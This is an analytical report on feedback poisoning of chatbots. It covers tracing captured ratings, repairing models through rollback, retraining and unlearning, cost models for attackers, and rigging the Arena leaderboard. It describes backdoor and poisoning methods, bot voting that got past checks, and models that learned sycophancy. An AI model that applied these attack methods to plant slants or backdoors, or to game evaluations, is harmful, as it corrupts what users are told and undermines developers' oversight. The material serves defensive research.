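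In all three runs, the gradient of the planted word, taken where it occurred in real answers, matched the behavior. Tracing short passages may therefore work better than tracing whole answers, where many other words obscure the few important ones. This is only a lead, because the experiments used one planted word and a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a trait like sycophancy is not confined to one word.

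A developer that uses a separate reward model can avoid some of these problems. It can first find out which reward signal favors the behavior, as OpenAI did. If that signal is a reward model trained on ratings, the developer can search those ratings with the method of Min and colleagues, because they form a fixed dataset. This is harder for a company like Cursor, which turns users' responses directly into rewards.

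### What a developer has to record

All of these searches depend on records that a developer must start keeping before anything goes wrong.

| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Contributor | Adding up the influence of one account's ratings and looking for accounts that vote together |
| Time | Comparing ratings from before and after a burst or a public appeal |
| Batch and recruitment channel | Finding a bad source even if each person in it took part once |
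| Version of the model that wrote the answer | Separating a fault in the answers from a fault in the ratings |
| Versions of the models trained on the rating | Finding every release that a bad batch could have affected |
| Full text of the prompt and answer | Testing the rating against a suspicion that arises later |

Researchers have already run into gaps in such records. Blank and colleagues couldn't calculate how sycophantic the sources were for Tülu 3, another open model, because its dataset doesn't show which model wrote each answer. Nautiyal's training logs held only hashes, which are short codes computed from a text. Researchers can use hashes to check whether two texts are identical but can't recover the original text from them, so Nautiyal had to generate new answers to study instead of the ones the model had learned from.

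The contributor's identity and the full text are also the most private items on the list. Anthropic unlinks ratings from user IDs, which protects users if the data leaks. But a developer that does this can't add up one account's ratings later unless it keeps some other link between them.

A developer could replace each ID with a code that stays the same throughout one collection, and store the key separately or destroy it. Investigators could then see that 200 ratings came from one account without learning whose it was. This would protect users only partly, because people mention their jobs, illnesses and families to chatbots, and a linked set of conversations reveals more than any one of them. Changing the codes for each collection would limit how much could be linked, but if a group spread its ratings over several collections, its accounts would look new in each one.

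Deciding how long to keep the records is just as difficult. OpenAI took months to explain the goblins, so logs deleted after a month would not have helped with the early models. People may also ask a developer to delete their conversations, which removes the evidence but leaves its effect on the model. A group that expected an investigation would benefit from this.

A developer could delete the text of the conversations and keep the code, the time, the batch and a few influence scores. But those scores would cover only the biases the developer had already thought to test for, and checking for a newly suspected bias would require the deleted text.

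## Removing the influence of captured feedback from a trained model

Once a developer has traced a bad behavior to a set of ratings, it still has to undo what the model learned from them.

After a platform deletes manipulated votes, it can recalculate a note's score from the rest. In the earlier example, 70 like-minded raters and four accounts posing as their opponents gave a note a score of 0.42, enough for X to display it. If X deletes the four votes, the score returns to 0.28, where it would have been without the attack. Deleting just three of them is enough to take the note down, because the score falls to 0.33.

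A trained model does not store the votes it learned from as a list, so its developer cannot discard the captured ones and recount. The developer has five main ways to repair the model, listed here roughly from the bluntest to the most precise. The last, unlearning, changes the model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain training examples.

| Repair | What it removes | Main cost | Good feedback lost | How to check it |
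|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Nothing from the model; it only steers replies | Very little | None | Ask about the fault in many different ways |
| Rollback | Everything learned since the older version | About a day, plus recent improvements | All of it since that version, until the next training run | Test the older version for the same fault |
| Retraining without the bad ratings | The effect of the ratings the developer found | A training run and a new round of tests | Honest ratings flagged by mistake | Measure the fault again and look for ratings the search missed |
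| Corrective training | Nothing directly; new examples compete with the bad ones | Writing examples and a short training run | None | Test again after any further training |
| Unlearning | The effect of the bad ratings, if it works | Less computing than retraining, but often some accuracy | Sometimes skills learned from good data | Compare with a model trained without the bad ratings |

### New instructions and older versions

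A developer can change the system prompt within hours, as OpenAI did before it rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o. This works well for faults that a short instruction can describe. To counter a planted claim, the developer could add the correct facts to the prompt, but they would have to appear in every conversation to reach the one in a million that needs them. A filter that checks replies for the claim would be a cleaner solution.

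Neither the prompt nor the filter changes the model, which is why *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) classes them as external controls. The fault can come back if someone uses the model without that prompt or filter, for example a business customer that writes its own instructions.

A rollback replaces the faulty model but also discards every improvement made since the older version. If a developer releases an update every ten weeks, going back one version loses about ten weeks of progress. If a group has been voting for six months, the developer may have to go back three versions, to a model that also lacks recent safety fixes. The honest ratings from those months are still stored, so the next training run can use them.

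Rollback works best when the developer notices the fault soon after a release. It would have worked poorly against the goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models, which had spread through several generations before anyone found the cause.

### Retraining when some bad ratings remain

Retraining an entire language model is extremely expensive, but captured feedback enters near the end of training, so a developer that saved a copy from just before that stage can restart from there. Meta's reinforcement-learning run on heart reactions took only one or two days. The developer would also have to repeat any later training and the tests before release, which might take longer than the run.

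Retraining from scratch without the bad ratings is the most reliable repair if the developer has found all of them. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied what happens when only some of the bad data has been found. They added a small mark and a false label to 500 of an image classifier's training images, 1% of the total. The classifier learned to give that label to any image with the mark. When they left out 80% of the altered images and retrained from scratch, the remaining 100 were still enough to teach the classifier to do this.

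A second test used labels swapped between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Here the benefit of retraining grew steadily as more of the wrong labels were found.

In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to how much the bad examples have in common. If someone mislabels images at random, each one that a developer misses has little effect beyond that image. But a model can learn a pattern shared by the bad examples from just a few of them and apply it everywhere. Captured feedback aimed at one claim has such a pattern, since every vote favors the same side.

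Suppose a group has cast 1,000 votes for a false claim, and the developer finds three-quarters of them. Retraining would still include the other 250. Nobody appears to have tested this exact case, but experiments on a small model suggest that 250 votes could be enough to plant the claim again, at least in a model of that size. Hillel and colleagues measured an effect from as few as 100 poisoned votes, and most of their main results came from 200. The effect on open questions might still be small, as it usually was in those experiments.

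To leave no more than r bad votes out of N, the developer has to find a share of at least

1 − r/N

A larger attack is easier to notice, but the developer has to find a larger share of its votes. If leaving 100 of the attacker's votes in the training data is still too many, the developer must find more than 90% of them in an attack of 1,000 votes, and more than 99% in an attack of 10,000.

A developer that knows which claim the group planted can avoid this problem by dropping every rating on the subject, honest or not. If the subject is an obscure company, that might mean losing a few dozen honest ratings. Partial detection is more dangerous when the group's accounts have also rated subjects that nobody has thought to check, or when the group has spread a mild slant over thousands of conversations.

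Discarding too much feedback is usually safer than discarding too little. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) traced poisoned images from a single wrong prediction, then compared ways of removing their effect. Retraining or continuing to train on the remaining images still worked when many innocent images were discarded, while two methods that were more targeted lost a lot of accuracy. This matters for preference data because influence scores flag many sound ratings along with the bad ones. Surveys of public values are an exception, because dropping honest ratings there can change the result.

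### Adding examples that correct the fault

In corrective training, a developer who knows what the model gets wrong writes examples of the right answer and trains the model a little more on them, without having to find any bad ratings. For a planted claim, a few hundred comparisons that favor the true statement might be enough, though this would need testing.

Further training has to include examples that address the fault itself. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) reports that ordinary further training left an attack's success rate at 100% in an image model that had learned to misclassify any picture with a hidden trigger. In the tests by Goel and colleagues, continued training on the unflagged images also did poorly at correcting the model's response to marked images. Clean examples don't contain the mark, so training on them does little to change how a model responds to it.

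Switching the labels of suspect comparisons, so that they directly oppose the original feedback, worked better for OLMo 2 than removing the comparisons, though it hurt the model's math score.

Corrective training may also hide what the model learned earlier without removing it. The model could learn to answer the developer's new questions correctly but still repeat the false claim when someone asks about the subject in a different way.

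### Early results on unlearning

Unlearning is meant to achieve the same result as retraining with a fraction of the computing. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under nearly ideal conditions. Each method received the complete list of poisoned examples and could use up to a tenth of the computing used in the original training. Some methods continued training on the clean data, while others reversed the training steps for the poisoned examples or retrained only the model's last layers.

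They tested the methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, an early language model they had trained to judge movie reviews. One attack lowered the classifier's overall accuracy, and others made a model give wrong answers in chosen cases. Another kind did no visible harm but added faint random noise to some examples, so that the researchers could later check whether the model still carried traces of it.

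None of the eight methods undid all the attacks. In one test, poisoning had cut the image classifier's accuracy to 81.7%, and retraining without the poisoned images raised it to 89.2%. Continued training on clean images came close, at 87.7%, but it usually failed against other kinds of attack. Reversing the training steps left the classifier here no better than random guessing. That method had some success against other attacks on image models, but not against attacks on GPT-2.

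Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect of poisoned examples is hard to remove. Poisoned examples move a model further than ordinary ones do, so undoing their effect takes more steps than a small compute budget allows. They also seem to move it in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, which would explain why general further training often leaves a planted behavior untouched. Experiments on much simpler models supported both ideas.

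Goel and colleagues had more success with a method that shrinks the weights (the adjustable numbers in a model) that matter far more to the bad examples than to the rest. Given only 10% of the marked images, it removed the effect of the mark. But it lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points on one set of images and three on another, and it didn't help at all with the swapped labels. The confusion between classes that those labels caused was spread across many weights, unlike the effect of the mark, which depended heavily on a few.

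A narrow planted claim might depend on a few weights in the same way, but a general habit such as flattery probably wouldn't, so this method would be a poor choice for removing it.

### What newer methods can do

Schoepf and colleagues designed their method, REM, for developers who have found only some of the bad data. It works in four steps:

1. Add spare capacity to the trained model.
2. Unlearn the known bad examples from the original part, which also damages some of its useful knowledge.
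3. Train the enlarged model on all the data again, steering the bad examples into the spare part while the original part recovers.
4. Delete the spare part.

The third step also tends to draw in bad examples that nobody has identified. Schoepf and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of corrupted images, with 10% to 100% of the bad examples identified. On average, the repaired image classifier labeled 81% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 54% after retraining and 35% with no repair. Its accuracy on ordinary images was about the same as after retraining. This is the best evidence that a developer can do better than retraining when its list of bad examples is incomplete, but it comes only from image classifiers.

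Another approach treats a bad behavior as a direction in the model's weights. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, take a faulty model and deliberately train a copy to behave worse. The difference between the two sets of weights shows which way the bad behavior lies, so they subtract it:

repaired weights = faulty weights − α · (worse weights − faulty weights)

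Here α sets the strength of the correction. They tested the correction on models that link images with text and contained backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. When they knew the trigger, they removed 99% of the backdoor's effect and kept 96% of the model's accuracy on clean images. When they had to guess the trigger, they kept over 90% of that accuracy.

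Removal can do more damage to the model. *Subtract the Corruption* applies similar arithmetic without the original training data, which would help a developer that has deleted its users' conversations. The method cut the success rate of a hidden trigger from 100% to about 2%, but the model lost 3 to 18 percentage points of accuracy.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) provides early evidence from language models that summarize documents. Its poisoned examples made the summaries toxic, biased or wrong without a trigger, which makes it the closest of these studies to captured feedback. The defense used influence scores and checks on the text to find suspect examples, then reversed the training on them. On average, this restored 85% of the original behavior and was four to six times more efficient than full retraining. Against attackers who adapted to the defense, for instance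 by keeping each example's influence moderate, it restored 78% to 82%.

About a fifth of the damage still remains in the harder cases. The attacker also wrote complete summaries as the poisoned examples, and so had more control than someone who can only vote on a chatbot's replies.

A developer may sometimes be able to remove faults that it hasn't found. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that unlearning one backdoor in a language model can suppress others. It proposes that a developer plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of removing an attacker's as well. An attacker who knew about this could try to build a backdoor that works differently enough from the developer's to survive.

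*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a version of this procedure in 115 experiments. Planting the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and unlearning it removed nearly all the rest. When an agent contained up to four backdoors, planting erased only about 36%. Removing one known backdoor then eliminated 52 of the 60 others. These results are encouraging for hidden triggers, but a chatbot that has come to favor one side of a dispute has no trigger, so vaccination may not work on it.

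Methods such as REM might remove the effect of bad ratings that the developer has missed, which is a stronger reason to choose unlearning for captured feedback than the saving in computing. If repeating the feedback stage takes two days, a perfect method that used a tenth of the computing would save less than two days.

### Repairing the reward model and the chatbot

A developer that uses a reward model has to repair both the reward model and the chatbot. Repairing the reward model alone doesn't change the chatbot, which has already learned its habits and doesn't use the reward model's scores when it answers. If the developer repairs only the chatbot, further training with the same reward model would teach it the fault again.

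Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, propose a repair for both. They point out that a developer can't unlearn a comparison directly from a chatbot trained in this way, because the chatbot writes single answers and never saw the comparison. Their method starts with a list of prompts that get bad answers, traces those answers to particular comparisons, and then has two stages:

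1. **Reward model.** Reverse the original training on the traced comparisons, so that the reward model becomes less inclined to agree with them.
2. **Chatbot.** Train the chatbot to earn high scores from the repaired reward model on the prompts that got bad answers, with a penalty for changing its answers to the other prompts.

The second stage maximizes

average new reward on the bad prompts − β · D on the other prompts

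where D measures how far the chatbot has moved from its old answers and β sets the size of the penalty.

The first stage can overcorrect. In the earlier voting example, 20 false votes reduced the gap between two answers' scores from 1.0 to 0.44. Reversing the training on those votes widens the gap again, but nothing makes it stop at 1.0. At a gap of 3, the reward model would predict that 95% of people prefer answer A, when only 73% of the honest voters did. Refitting the scores to the 100 honest votes would give the right gap. Retraining the reward model is also likely to take much less computing than retraining the chatbot, so a developer with a good list of bad ratings should probably retrain the reward model and save unlearning for harder cases.

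Liu and colleagues object to full retraining because a comparison that misleads the model on one prompt may help it on another. This argument is good when applied to ordinary noisy feedback, which they tested, but weaker when applied to ratings from accounts that a group created to cheat.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on dialogue and summarization with models of up to seven billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the trained models' answers to the starting models' answers 67% to 71% of the time before the repair and 73% to 80% of the time after it. On the prompts that had received bad answers, GPT-4 preferred the repaired models' answers to the unrepaired models' answers 73% to 81% of the time. Across all the prompts the developers had set aside for checking, it did so 69% to 75% of the time. Liu and colleagues take this lower range as a sign that the repair may have slightly harmed answers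 that were already good, but it could also mean that those answers improved less.

The penalty in the second stage holds the chatbot close to its old answers on every prompt where those answers looked fine. An answer containing a plausible false claim would look fine, so a repair after an attack could preserve any part of the attack that the developer hadn't noticed.

Developers who train the chatbot directly on comparisons have only one model to repair. Each comparison changed the chatbot itself, so the mismatch that Liu and colleagues describe doesn't arise.

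### Checking that the repair worked

Yoon, Jun and No argue that researchers should call a repair "unlearning" only if the repaired model closely matches one retrained without the bad data. Many tests check only whether the model has stopped giving a certain answer. If captured feedback had taught a chatbot a false claim about a company, the chatbot could pass such a test by refusing to discuss the company at all, whereas a chatbot never trained on that feedback would answer questions about the company normally.

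The right target is often the model's original rate of choosing the false claim, rather than zero. Before Hillel and colleagues planted their false financial headline, the model already chose it 34% of the time, so a repair that brought the rate back to about 34% would have removed the votes' influence. Lowering it to 5% would improve the model further, and a developer might well want that, but it wouldn't show that the votes' other effects had gone.

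A repaired model can also return to its earlier behavior. Yoon, Jun and No cite studies in which material supposedly removed from a model came back when someone reworded the question, trained the model a little more, or stored its weights with less precision to make it cheaper to run. Developers routinely do the last two, so they should test the version that users will get, and test it again after each update.

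*An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) found a related problem in methods that reward a model for forgetting. The model can raise its score by taking a new shortcut. The study recommends checking several things together, including whether the model refuses too much and whether it reveals the unwanted material when asked questions that weren't used in training.

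Privacy tests can also be misleading. In a common one, an outsider tries to tell from a model's behavior whether a certain example was in its training data. Most of the removal methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tried did well on that test, but the noise the researchers had added to the training data showed that traces of the poisoned examples remained.

A developer could borrow the noise idea to test its repair methods. It could add a few hundred votes for a harmless invented fact to a test copy of its data, train a model on that copy, and see whether a repair team given only part of the list of added votes can remove the fact from the model. Training another model without those votes would show the developer what the repair should achieve. A failed test would be a clear warning, though a successful one wouldn't prove that a real repair had worked.

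### When other models have learned from the faulty one

Developers often reuse a model's answers to train its successors. Deleting the captured ratings doesn't change those answers, so the group can still influence a successor even if the successor's training data contains none of the group's ratings.

How much of the fault passes on probably depends on how common it is. Suppose a developer trains a successor on a million of the faulty model's replies, chosen at random. If a tenth of the replies are flattering, the successor learns from about 100,000 flattering examples. If a planted claim turns up in one reply in two million, as in the earlier example, the successor's data has only about a 39% chance of containing it even once. Reused replies should therefore pass on broad habits easily, but most narrow claims should disappear. A narrow claim could still pass on if the developer deliberately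 collected replies on that subject or built the successor from the faulty model's weights.

Searching the reused answers works for a fault that a word or phrase can identify, such as the goblins, but less well for a general tendency, such as giving in to users, which OLMo 3 learned from answers that looked harmless. To fix such a tendency, the developer may have to discard everything the faulty model wrote, repair that model, generate new answers with it and then retrain the successor.

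Yoon, Jun and No give the example of a model that learned from another model's mathematical reasoning without permission. Its developer could stop it from answering the problems in that data, but it might still apply the skill it had learned to thousands of other problems. A successor that learned a slanted way of weighing evidence would be just as hard to correct one answer at a time.

One correction might work for several affected models if they share the same base. Abdelraheem and colleagues calculated the direction of a backdoor in one image model, and subtracting it also corrected models trained on other sets of images that contained the same trigger. Nobody has shown that this would work for a slant that came from people's ratings.

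Other companies may also have trained models on the faulty model's answers, and the original developer can't repair those models. The developer can tell these companies which version was faulty and when it was in use, so that those that recorded where their training data came from can find the affected answers.

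## What attackers stand to gain and what an attack costs

A developer that can't prevent every attack or fully repair the damage may still be fairly safe if attacks cost more than they are worth to the attacker. An attacker pays for a particular change to the model, and most changes reach only the users who ask about a particular subject. The argument that the stakes are higher in training than on social media assumes instead that a captured model could mislead all its users.

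### The attacker's sum

An attacker's expected profit is

p · r · t · v − (A + V + E)

Here p is the chance that the attack works, r is how many people it reaches per day or week, t is how long it lasts, and v is what reaching one person is worth to the attacker. A is the cost of accounts and V is the cost of casting votes. E is the expected loss from exposure, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss.

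The table compares removing one note from X with planting one false claim about an obscure company in a chatbot that sends a billion replies a week. Most of the figures are guesses, which the table marks as assumed.

| | Removing a note | Planting a claim in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1 in 2 (assumed) | 1 in 8 (assumed) |
| People reached | 100,000 a day (assumed) | 500 a week (assumed) |
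| Duration | 2 days (assumed) | 10 weeks (assumed) |
| Value per person | 1 cent (assumed) | $1 (assumed) |
| **Expected gain** | **$1,000** | **$625** |
| Accounts | $230 for ten (partly assumed) | $300 for 100 (assumed) |
| Votes | 50 cents for ten | $2,000 for 10,000 (assumed) |
| Exposure | 1% chance of losing $10,000 (assumed) | 1% chance of losing $10,000 (assumed) |
| **Expected profit** | **about $670** | **−$1,775** |

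The $230 is the earlier correction to Selvam and colleagues' $30.50 estimate for moving a note. The chatbot column continues the example in which a subject comes up once in a million replies and the model repeats the claim half the time. If the developer uses one rating in 50, the attacker has to cast 10,000 votes to get about 200 into training. Each vote costs more than on X because the attacker must first get the chatbot to produce the claim. But reaching one person is worth more, because someone who asks about a company may be about to buy from it.

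On these figures, an attacker would profit from removing the note but not from planting the claim. Removing the note breaks even if each reader is worth a third of a cent, whereas planting the claim in the chatbot requires each reader to be worth $3.84. A company whose rival sells expensive machinery might gladly pay that much.

The calculation changes when people ask about the subject more often. The next table keeps the attacker's costs and chance of success the same, and still uses the assumptions that the developer trains on a million ratings and that one misled reader in 100,000 complains.

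| Share of replies on the subject | People misled in ten weeks if the attack works | Honest ratings on the subject in training | Complaints | Break-even value per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 5,000 | 1 | Probably none | $3.84 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500,000 | 100 | 5 | 4 cents |
| 1 in 100 | 50 million | 10,000 | 500 | 0.04 cents |

The last row overstates what the attacker could achieve, because the attacker's 200 votes would face 10,000 honest ratings. Matching them would take 500,000 votes from 5,000 accounts and cost about $115,000, which is still only 2 cents for each person the attacker could expect to mislead. But a developer that looked for linked accounts would almost certainly find 5,000 of them, and the complaints might end the attack early.

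A group with plenty of money and a popular subject, such as a government or a large company, therefore has more to gain from attacking training than from attacking a note. For most others, a note is the better target. Developers should probably worry most about subjects like the one in the middle row, which reach many people but attract too few honest ratings to outvote an attacker.

### What the attacker can't see

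The one-in-eight chance of success assumes even odds for each of three conditions: the developer trains on the votes, its filters let them through, and its other training signals don't outweigh them. Meta's separate scores for helpfulness and safety are examples of such signals, which would penalize a slant that made answers noticeably worse but might not penalize a plausible falsehood about an obscure company.

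If a developer updates its model every ten weeks, an attacker gets about five attempts a year. A failed attempt doesn't show what kept the votes from changing the model, so the attacker might buy more accounts when the real obstacle was a safety score.

The attacker can recognize success much more easily, because they know which question to ask. Suppose their votes raised the rate of a false answer from 5% to 10%. Asking the old and new models about 430 times each would usually reveal the difference, at little cost. The developer could run the same test but doesn't know which subject the attacker targeted. So opacity hinders the attacker mainly before the new model is released, and after that it is more of an obstacle for the developer.

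The next version may also erase the attack's effect. If a developer starts each update from an older model and trains it only on new ratings, the attacker has to pay for a new attack every ten weeks. If the developer keeps the old ratings, or trains on the old model's answers, the effect of a single attack could last for several versions. Rapid retraining like Cursor's could remove a change within hours, but it would also let an attacker run several experiments a day.

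### Rigging a public leaderboard

Public leaderboards that rank AI models by popular vote are the closest real test of these incentives. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a user enters a prompt, compares answers from two unnamed models and votes for one before Arena reveals the names. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which most reward models also use.

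A high rank brings a developer publicity and customers, and outsiders can profit by betting on it. According to Struct, which tracks prediction markets, 12,396 traders exchanged about $6 million on whether Google would have the top-scoring model on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. Castle, a security company, points out that a bettor needs a false ranking to last only until the bet pays out. If someone held contracts that would pay $100,000, raising the chance of winning from 20% to 70% would add $50,000 to the expected payout.

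Votes on Arena might also influence training directly. Arena's policy on testing models, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says that Arena shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models with their developers to help improve the models. The policy doesn't say whether developers train on the votes.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates how many votes it takes to change a model's rank. The researchers, who worked with Arena's staff, showed that a simple classifier could identify the model behind an answer with over 95% accuracy. They then added an attacker to a simulation based on about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker voted only when the target model seemed to be one of the two being compared, so most conversations produced no vote.

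| Change in rank | Votes | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The researchers put the cost of the attack at

(number of accounts × price per account) + (number of actions × price per action) + cost of the classifier

Without defenses, an attack would cost little more than the $440 needed to build the classifier. If Arena rejected repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new prompt and classifier for each conversation, which would cost about $2.20 per conversation. Moving a model from fifth to first would then cost around $450,000. This defense wouldn't work against a developer that had hidden a recognizable mark in its own model's text.

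Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that replacing 10% of 55,000 votes with votes for a target model raised each of three models by at least four places. Replacing 10% with random votes moved two of the three by five places, so careless voters can do almost as much damage as hostile ones. They also had a program submit 100 prompts to the live site. It got past the bot checks and voted, choosing only ties to avoid distorting the ranking.

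A fifth of the answers in that live test came from a family of models released two days later. Arena shows new models more often, which helps users compare them quickly but also gives an attacker more chances to vote for them.

Rigging doesn't always require dishonest votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested several strategies using about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Manipulated votes amounting to less than 2% of the total raised many models by two or three places. Some of these votes were on pairs that didn't include the target model, because lowering a rival's score also helps. Another test added copies of real comparisons in a language in which the target did well. Every added vote matched someone's actual preference, so a filter for false votes would not have caught them. Chatbot users choose what to ask, so a group could slant training feedback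 in the same way.

### How many forged votes a ranking can withstand

In the simulations, close contests are easy to tip. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) provides a way to calculate how many forged votes a lead can survive. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with $1 and bets 2% of their money on model A before each vote between A and B. Their fortune, K, grows by 2% when A wins and shrinks by 2% when A loses.

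If A is no better than B and every vote is genuine, the chance that K ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. Each forged vote can multiply K by at most 1.02. With at most a 5% chance of error, A's lead is therefore real unless attackers have forged more than this many votes:

ln(K / 20) / ln(1.02)

If A wins 6,000 of 10,000 votes, the lead can withstand about 1,770 forged votes. If A wins 5,100, the method can't confirm the lead even if nobody has cheated. Changing an existing vote does more damage than adding a new one, so the method has to allow roughly twice as much for each altered vote.

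On 1.8 million real Arena votes, Khosravi and Huo found that the rankings of clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. When they checked all pairs at once, they couldn't confirm that a May 2024 version of GPT-4o was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer could run the same calculation on its preference data, but it would need thousands of votes on the same choice, and developers rarely have that many.

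### What Arena has changed

The researchers who worked with Arena's staff recommended requiring users to log in, limiting how often each account can vote, and looking for unusual voters. Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users, and it was adding logins and another bot check.

The researchers also tested a defense that deliberately makes the leaderboard less transparent by publishing slightly altered scores. Ordinary users tend to prefer the same models, so an attacker who votes at random on pairs without the target stands out. The attacker can avoid this by copying the published ranking on those pairs, but if Arena has altered the scores, the copied votes will differ from the real crowd's. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the leaderboard less accurate. The researchers concede that no defense could stop someone who hires enough people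 to cast normal-looking votes.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records what the company has done since. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. In January 2026 it started applying its filters more consistently, including one for answers that reveal which model wrote them. The rankings hardly changed, which could mean that there was little manipulation or that the filters missed it. In March it stopped letting members of its Discord community vote on one another's AI-generated videos, so that only the person who wrote the prompt could vote.

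Arena also turns a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and has counted the resulting votes since May 2026. It presents this as a way to collect more votes, not as a defense, but it resembles X's recheck on requested ratings because an attacker can't choose which chats become comparisons. Arena's leaderboard for AI agents, launched in June, relies partly on user behavior, such as whether users download the files an agent produces. Faking this behavior would probably take more work than clicking a vote button.

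It is unclear whether anyone has rigged the leaderboard. In January 2025 the operator said it knew of no attempts. Someone later claimed on a forum to have rigged votes and profited from two bets on the ranking. The operator replied that it had defenses against such attacks, but commenters noticed that it didn't say it had blocked this attack.

### Whether larger models need more poison

The effort needed to attack a model also depends on whether larger models take more poisoned examples to corrupt. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion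 parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest's, so the attack's success depended far more on the number of documents than on their share of the data.

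The team got a similar result for fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adjust a model's behavior. They taught two models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples when there were 100,000 clean ones as when there were 1,000. This supports Hillel and colleagues' argument that the number of poisoned votes matters more than their share. If the result holds for votes, collecting more honest feedback wouldn't protect a developer much, but training on a random sample of all the ratings still would.

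But documents are more powerful than votes because the attacker writes every word of a document, whereas a vote only favors or opposes something the model has already written. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), all chosen by the attacker, while 250 thumbs-up ratings convey 250 choices. Clean data also contains almost nothing about an invented trigger phrase, so it doesn't train the model to respond to the phrase differently. By contrast, honest users may contradict a claim about a real company.

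Anthropic says the result applies to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor, but they didn't test whether one would survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives some evidence on whether a slant planted through online discussions survives such training. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

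Poisoning documents can still be a better value than buying votes. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, an attacker could poison 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million web images for about $60. That is 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each, compared with the 20 cents assumed here for a vote on a chatbot's reply. Votes do have an advantage, because they enter near the end of training and less training follows that could weaken their effect. Even so, an attacker who can publish text that developers are likely to collect may see little reason to pay for votes, and a developer that secures its feedback may only push such an attacker toward documents.

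### Attempts on real training feedback

As of December 2026, no public report documents an organized group capturing the feedback used to train a released chatbot. Meta reported no coordination behind the adversarial feedback from its users, and OpenAI reported none behind GPT-4o's flattery.

The lack of reported attacks is strong evidence that few have happened only if someone would be likely to discover and report them. If each attack has a 50% chance of being discovered and reported, five attacks would all go unreported only 3% of the time. If the chance is 2%, even 30 attacks would all go unreported 55% of the time.

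A crude attack that changed a chatbot's behavior on a popular subject would probably be closer to the first case, since many users would see the result. The absence of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that such attacks are rare or usually fail. It is very weak evidence about small attacks on obscure subjects, because only the developer can search the chatbot's feedback for them and may not want to publicize what it finds.

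Attackers may also have had better options than training feedback so far. On a leaderboard, they can see the effect of their votes and can get a payout on a known date, and web documents are cheaper to plant. Training feedback would become a more attractive target if those attacks became harder, or if developers retrained often enough for attackers to learn from each attempt.
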